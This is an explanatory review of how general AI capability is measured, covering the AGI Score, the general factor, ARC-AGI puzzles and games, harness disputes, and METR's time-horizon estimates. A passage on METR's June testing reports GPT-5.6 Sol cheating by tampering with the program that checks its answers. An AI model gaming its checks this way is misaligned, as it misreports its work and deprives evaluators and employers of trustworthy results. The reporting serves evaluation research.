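Any average also assumes that a point represents the same amount of ability wherever a system earns it. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores do not meet this assumption. A small increase in a score may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any, and someone who gets six sums out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. If points do not measure equal amounts of ability even within mathematics, it is harder to say how many points of mathematics equal a point of hearing.

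The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the latest version of CHC theory has about 16 broad abilities, so the ten in the AGI Score do not follow from the theory alone. The paper also cites a proposal by the psychologist Joel Schneider and McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, to group knowledge, literacy and mathematics under a wider dimension, acquired knowledge. If the AGI Score counted those three as one ability and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 47% with no change in what it can do.

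Strengths also hide weaknesses within each of the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but 0 for adaptation, one component of that ability. When Fourati recalculated the score as a weighted geometric mean, it fell to 19%. Hearing fell from 60% to nearly 0 because GPT-5 scored 0 for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Anyone who objects to averaging across abilities therefore has to explain why averaging within them is acceptable. But if the strict rule also applied to components, an otherwise brilliant system would score 0 overall for lacking musical ability.

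### The general factor in people

Psychologists add up scores on different abilities, and one justification is the general factor, g, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. g accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

A simple model treats each score as partly g and partly something specific to the test:

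score = *λ* × g + specific part

With everything in standard units, *λ* is the correlation between the test and g. If *λ* is 0.7 for every test, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is about what psychologists find, so one test is a poor guide to another. But the specific parts tend to cancel out when an examiner averages many tests, and the average of ten such tests would correlate at about 0.95 with g. This is why a few hours of testing can give an examiner some information about abilities that were never tested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that independently designed sets of tests yield almost the same g, and that g predicts education, health and performance at work.

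None of this proves that g is a single cause in the mind. Godfrey Thomson argued a century ago that tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes. Another explanation is that abilities help each other develop during childhood. Either would produce the same correlations without a single cause. Under all these explanations, a few test scores can predict many others, provided that the person tested comes from the population in which the correlations were found. A machine does not come from that population, so a large vocabulary does not guarantee that it can remember what happened yesterday.

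### The general factor in AI systems

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests, using data from March 2024. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation, more than in people. They had expected the tests to form four groups corresponding to CHC abilities, but the only group they found beneath the general factor combined knowledge with reading. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so the general factor may look stronger than it would on a broader set of tests. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether the scores reflected intelligence or accumulated achievement.

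More recent collections show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this agreement by fitting a statistical model that places every system on one scale of general capability, rather than assigning weights by hand. The scale can compare systems that never took the same test, but it has no built-in point at which a system matches an adult. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI removed the main dimension from the scores and found a second pattern in what was left, which it named after Anthropic's Claude models.

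Benchmark scores correlate partly because AI models improve over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the same way, primary school children with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age.

Krakauer tried to separate progress from shared ability. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. His main analysis covered the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

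| Models | Number | Variation captured by the main component |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| Released from September 2024, on four benchmarks | 4 | 64% |

The main component remains after the time trend is removed, so progress alone does not explain it. The "fall" in the title is the drop from 92% to 77% and then 64%. Krakauer attributes it to companies beginning to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, coding and the use of tools, after all following the same approach of building larger models with more data.

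The evidence for that explanation is weak. Seven models per period is a very small sample, and the group of four was too small for the significance test that Krakauer ran on the other groups. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark. This can weaken correlations even if the models have not specialised.

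Krakauer also subtracted the main component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but much of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main component, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. The same subtraction would give an average of −0.25 for five completely unrelated tests. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative.

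Model size is another possible source of the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and stretched the scale of scores near its ends, where a small change can mean a lot. Two factors of similar strength (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%) replaced the dominant factor. Kearns attributes the original result to a confusion of size with ability. But stretching the scale without including size produced almost the same split, so the number of factors seems to depend heavily on the scale used to measure performance.

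These results support using a new model's ranks on several text benchmarks to make a good guess at its rank on another. The correlations cannot show that a top-ranked model remembers last week's meeting, because the benchmarks do not test that. Adding a memory test that every model failed would not weaken the general factor. In a related criticism, the *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three factors in language models where Ilić and Gignac found one, and argues that finding the structure of AI abilities requires tests covering most aspects of intelligence.

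### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence and personality tests lose their usual meaning when a language model takes them. Psychologists choose the questions and interpret the scores using data from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. The paper compares this to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

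The technical requirement is measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A vocabulary test full of cricket terms would fail the test of invariance between English and American readers, since an American who knew just as many words would score lower. Researchers usually check for invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups and seeing whether each question has the same relationship to the ability. For AI, it is unclear what the second group should be. Thousands of models are available online, but many are variants of a few originals, and researchers have not agreed on whether a single model resembles one person or a whole population.

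In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) offer evidence that one test can reveal different weaknesses in people and models. In a test of spatial working memory, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, which rose to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 in one condition when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information, so it had trouble using information it already had.

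In one set of pattern puzzles, people averaged 81% when the patterns were shown as pictures and about 44% when they were written as symbols, while the models did better with symbols. The human samples were tiny, and the scores will soon be out of date because the models were from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that a model and a person with equal scores for "working memory" may fail at different tasks.

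The objection is weaker against the AGI Score than against an IQ score. An IQ test uses puzzles that nobody needs to solve in daily life to measure something else. *A Definition of AGI* mostly lists tasks that a system should be able to do, such as transcribing speech, and accurate transcription demonstrates that ability however the system produces it. Invariance becomes essential when someone uses the scores to predict abilities outside the list, as employers do with people. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress. But they note that the rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model's lead over people on one task may not hold on the next.

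### A profile instead of a total

Critics of CHC theory include Howard Gardner and others, who argue that a single general factor hides abilities worth separating, and Robert Sternberg, who argues that it favours analytical reasoning over creative and practical thinking. If they are right, a list drawn from CHC theory may leave out abilities that matter in both people and machines. The four CHC groups also did not appear among language models, which is another reason not to treat the theory's categories as natural divisions of machine ability.

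A defender of the ten abilities can accept most of this and still use the list as a checklist. A buyer who sees a 0 for memory storage learns of a weakness that the overall score of 57% doesn't show, whether or not memory is a distinct factor in machines. Fourati also says that no single number, including the coherence measure, can fully capture general intelligence. When the ten scores are reported separately, each user can decide how much weight to give each one. A company that wants recorded calls transcribed can look at hearing and ignore calculus, while one that wants an assistant for a year-long project should look first at memory.

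Profiles of the ten scores can rank two systems only if one is at least as good as the other in every ability. They also don't settle how much weakness is compatible with general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks in every ability, so the total is unnecessary for deciding whether a system qualifies. Anyone who wants a lower bar has to decide which weaknesses to allow. If the bar is a total of 90%, that depends only on how many points each weakness takes off the total.

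## Test scores and the ability to learn new skills

Neither a total score nor a profile of scores shows how a system acquired its abilities. Two pupils may both get full marks in French when one has taken lessons for a year and the other grew up in Lyon. The mark is accurate for both, but a teacher would need to know how they had learned French to judge which of them would learn Japanese faster. François Chollet thinks intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that most AI tests don't measure this.

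### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a score measures skill, and that a developer with enough resources can "buy" skill at almost any task without producing intelligence. For example, an engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ question can write a program that always answers that type correctly. The engineer did the thinking, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

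The other way is to add training data. A program could store a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and handle any new situation by looking up the closest stored one. With enough examples, it would play well but still be unable to handle anything unlike them. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

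People overrate AI systems that perform well on a task because, in humans, such performance does show a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that they can also use to learn other things. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such ability. Chollet concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. On his view, even a model that passes a flawless calculus test without having seen the answers has shown only that it can do calculus.

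### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning applies to a stated range of tasks, and his measure has three main parts. Priors are whatever the system already has that bears on the task before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while it learns. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond the training situations. It is zero if the simplest method that handles the training examples also handles the test, and it rises as that method becomes less useful. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill:

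intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2,000. The hands in the final test are equally unlike the hands each of them practised on. If they started with the same knowledge, the quick learner did better by this measure. But if the quick learner was already a bridge champion, prior knowledge explains much of the speed.

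The full version of the measure uses algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure can find that length, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Large language models are also hard to measure in practice, because their priors include everything they learned in training, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

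The definition also has no natural pass mark, since Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. He regards human intelligence as specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a scatter of points by eye, but they did worse than a very simple rule when researchers asked them for the longest route. On this account, "adult level" means learning as efficiently as people do, over the range of things people can learn.

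*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical discussion in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable. A surgeon who needed twenty years of practice to master her trade may have been a slow learner, but patients would still be right to prefer her to a quick student. Chollet himself thinks a test of skill is fine when people only want the system to do the specified task. The ability to learn matters when the work will change in ways the system's designers cannot foresee, as it does in most jobs.

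### The ARC puzzles and training for the test

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as the idea of an object, and give the solver only a handful of examples to learn from. Because the rules vary, a solver cannot simply reuse the last answer.

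ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, tested the original private puzzles on two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that two to ten untrained members of the public attempted each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it. This doesn't mean that people typically score 100%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize lists the human average as 60%, but the post doesn't make clear which puzzles the figure covers.

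AI systems have since passed both figures that could reasonably be called adult level. The best entry in the public competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in ARC Prize's 2025 results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and three other teams passed 85%. The commercial model GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 95.8%.

Some of that rise may be due to contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The standard protection is to keep questions private, and ARC Prize reports leading scores only on puzzles that it does not publish. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, using the official harness both times. The private games may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap,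 but anyone who saw only the public score would have overestimated the model. The other common protection is to reword questions, as *Humanity's First Exam* does in its question families.

Neither remedy deals with a developer who has never seen the hidden questions but has practised on thousands of the same type. In the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That beats the previous year's winning score, although the two leaderboards use different puzzles. A model this small can hold little general knowledge, so most of its score presumably comes from training aimed at puzzles of this kind. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a related approach by Poetiq, a start-up that got OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles by adjusting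 the prompts and code around it. Methods like these can bring a system close to solving the dataset without giving it the broad ability the dataset is meant to measure.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player, human or model, gets no instructions and has to guess the goal by trying things and watching what changes, then plan how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so a player who got through the early levels without understanding them will get stuck. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the rest for its own tests and for competitions.

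The score depends on how many actions the player takes. ARC Prize counts any move that affects the game but doesn't count reasoning or the use of tools between moves. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs a larger number *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

A system that takes 40 actions where people take 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%, because the ratio of human actions to system actions is squared. This makes it useless to press buttons at random until something works. An unfinished level earns nothing. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, explains that later levels carry more weight.

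Actions correspond roughly to "experience" in Chollet's formula. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists several other resources that a learner might use up, including time, computing power and risk, and calls the decision to let the number of actions stand for them all "opinionated". The decision favours machines in one respect, because a model can do an enormous amount of computation between moves without lowering its score.

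ARC Prize set the human baseline with a controlled study of 458 people, described in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It recruited members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Participants attempted about nine games per session, all new to them. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

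At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) stated, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100% under the formula. Each level's median excludes people who gave up, and about half of those who finished took more actions than the median. Somebody who completed every level with 40% more actions than the baseline would score only 51%. OpenAI estimated from play records that the average tester scored 48%. The company had a motive to publish a low human figure because its own model was doing badly at the time, but the scoring rule does push the average well below 100%.

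### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, then among the strongest models available. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning between requests.

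Several models have since shown the same pattern. The best listed scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, except for GPT-6 Astra's. The later standard scores come from Faisal.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
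| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra learned the games with little trial and error. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for notes on where the objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs when guards and moving patrols appeared.

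Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed these explicit models of how a game works, which he had argued for years that AI needed. He said the key question was how robust the ability is. Weaker models' results also give some reason for caution about what the older puzzles measured. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Both test learning, but a model that is good at inferring a rule from examples evidently may not be good at discovering rules by experiment.

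### What the harness adds

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

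Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising a long session instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standardised setup, without any provider's special settings, so that models are compared fairly.

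The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applied the same objection to Astra's 99.9%. The title overstates the case, because an adapter that preserves reasoning contains no knowledge of the games and could not finish a level by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained and its history summarised in much the same way, scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on hidden ones, so most of the difference must come from the model.

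The standard harness does measure a real ability, that of selecting what to write down before losing the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, but its score with the adapter stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. The ranking of models also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Astra by eleven points with the standard harness but trails it slightly in the best listed scores.

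ARC Prize now publishes both results. It says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, but it is hard to see why, since the people in its human baseline could remember what they had been thinking two moves earlier. The adapter gives fairer conditions for comparing models with adults. A common interface has obvious advantages for comparing models with each other, and it also lets outsiders read the notes a model carries forward, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from them.

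A harness becomes a problem for Chollet's measure when its builders put their own understanding of the task into it. The Decoder describes one hand-built harness that reached 97.1% on a game already known. Much of that skill may have been its builders', like the engineer's solution to the IQ question. The provider adapter is different because OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the software would have to change for an unrelated task, such as preparing a tax return.

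Competition entries lie in between. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent around an open model from Alibaba that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder credits this result to many design and training choices together, not to any single component. A score like this measures the whole system, and dividing it between the model and the files would make little sense.

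All of these results concern learning within one game. Whether a system keeps what it learned for another day is a separate matter.

### Whether a new test moves the goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone, but the foundation and its co-founder Mike Knoop both declined to call the model AGI. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of what people can learn. In its games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite end. An apprentice electrician, by contrast, has to deal with faults that come and go, customers who describe them wrongly, and jobs that look finished when they are not. Marcus likewise expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended work and to do best where someone can check the answer.

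It is also unclear whether Astra learns "efficiently". Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Price is a poor measure of learning, and computing costs may fall. But a system that needs less experience than a person and far more computation is more efficient only if efficiency is measured by experience alone.

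Critics of such caution can point to a long history of people discounting what AI programs achieve. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a program did something like play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that it was "not thinking". ARC Prize is now on its third test and, according to Faisal, plans to launch a fourth in early 2027. In the spring it released its human data and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could fairly complain that a low score counted as evidence against AGI, but a near-perfect score six months later was considered inconclusive.

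Chollet replies to McCorduck that the critics were right about the programs, because the intelligence was in the people who wrote them. In his view, a program that plays checkers is only a product of their thinking. This argument works well for Deep Blue but less well for a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game for itself, which is much closer to what Chollet had said a test should measure.

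The logic of the test gives ARC Prize a better defence. Failure at games that untrained people can solve is strong evidence that a system lacks human-like generality, but success removes only that objection. Similarly, a learner driver must be able to reverse a car but needs other skills too to earn a licence. The foundation said at the launch that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it did not add this condition later.

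That defence holds only while ordinary adults can pass the new tests. ARC Prize intends its next test to measure what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. If untrained members of the public can do those tasks in a 90-minute session, the test will apply the same standard to another ability. If they mostly cannot, a system could fail the test and still learn as well as an ordinary adult.

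## How long a task AI can finish, and what it remembers

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take people about ten minutes each, but most jobs involve work that takes hours or weeks and depends on what happened earlier. A system could learn as fast as an adult in ten-minute stretches and still be unable to finish a week's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can get, in human working time, before an AI agent fails half the time.

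### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

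An AI agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. A program can check whether it succeeded. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR summarises the pattern by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

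Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

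The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. METR also counts only work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

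A horizon of several hours is measured against a good freelance engineer, who is far more skilled at these tasks than the ordinary adult. Most adults cannot program, so their horizon on these tasks would be close to zero, and even the models of 2025 would easily beat them.

### From minutes to days

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

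| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
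| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The rise is much larger than the uncertainty, but the individual figures are imprecise. GPT-5's estimate went up by 55% when METR changed the tasks. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first five rows predate that correction. The harness seems to matter less here than it did for ARC-AGI-3. When METR moved its tests to different software, the estimates for five models changed but stayed within the earlier error ranges.

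METR initially reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the enlarged set of tasks, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

By early 2026 the models failed few of the tasks, and METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

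Cheating caused a further problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent cheats in this sense when it gets a passing mark by a route that the task does not allow, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its answer. METR caught Sol doing so more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. R&D World reports the three horizons that followed from three ways of scoring those runs:

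- about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule
- 71 hours if it threw the cheating runs out, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

The upper end of that range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done properly, but it doesn't show whether Sol could have done the tasks without cheating.

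METR's more recent findings rely less on a single number. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's previous leading model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's text.

Later that month METR updated the whole measure with a new set of tasks, some of which take people far longer than any in the old one (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The report's title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.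 The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from less than half the central figure to more than five times it. If the new estimate were equally uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from two days to more than a month, though the added long tasks should have narrowed the range.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer than the 50% horizon, because someone who needs the work done can't rely on a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

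To judge whether that is a big drop, imagine an agent that has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*, and its 80% horizon would be

*h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × *h*

For GPT-5 that comes to 44 minutes. The actual figure is 25 minutes, which is worse than a constant failure rate would predict, but on long tasks GPT-5 does better than predicted. The two published horizons imply that *b* in the logistic formula is about 0.8, which gives the middle column below.

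| Human time for the task | GPT-5, fitted curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 44 minutes | 72% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

GPT-5 failed at more short tasks than the constant-failure agent and succeeded at more long ones, most likely because of differences between the tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon therefore depended mostly on which tasks it could do, and only partly on how often it made mistakes.

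The distinction affects how much a user gains by retrying failed tasks. If each attempt at any two-hour task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate to 75%. If instead a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail, and the rest succeed half the time, a second attempt raises the rate from 50% to only 58%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. The user also has to notice that the first attempt failed, which is easy when a program crashes but much harder when a report is subtly wrong.

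Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. An agent that gets each stage of a ten-stage project right 80% of the time, with nobody correcting its mistakes, will finish about one project in nine. At 99% per stage, it will finish nine in ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look like the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the horizon grows, but it doesn't give the horizon's length, which determines whether anyone can leave the agent unsupervised.

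*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu that asks why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports a much wider gap. It gives GPT-6 Astra 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. If the chance of failure were constant over the course of a task, the 80% figure would be 3.9 hours. But 12 hours is also METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and it conflicts with the working week that Faisal reports for Astra. The new tasks might account for some of the difference, or someone may have attached one model's figure to another. The two GPT-5 figures are safer evidence that the tasks a model can finish reliably are shorter than the longest ones it can sometimes finish.

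### How good the human times are

Errors in the human times carry over into every horizon. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires have never seen the code before. A program's maintainer might need 20 minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours. If an agent fixes it, METR counts that as a two-hour task, though the agent has saved the maintainer only 20 minutes. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours.

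Another bias makes the times too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if three people try a task and only the fastest one finishes, her time becomes the official length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every task length by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

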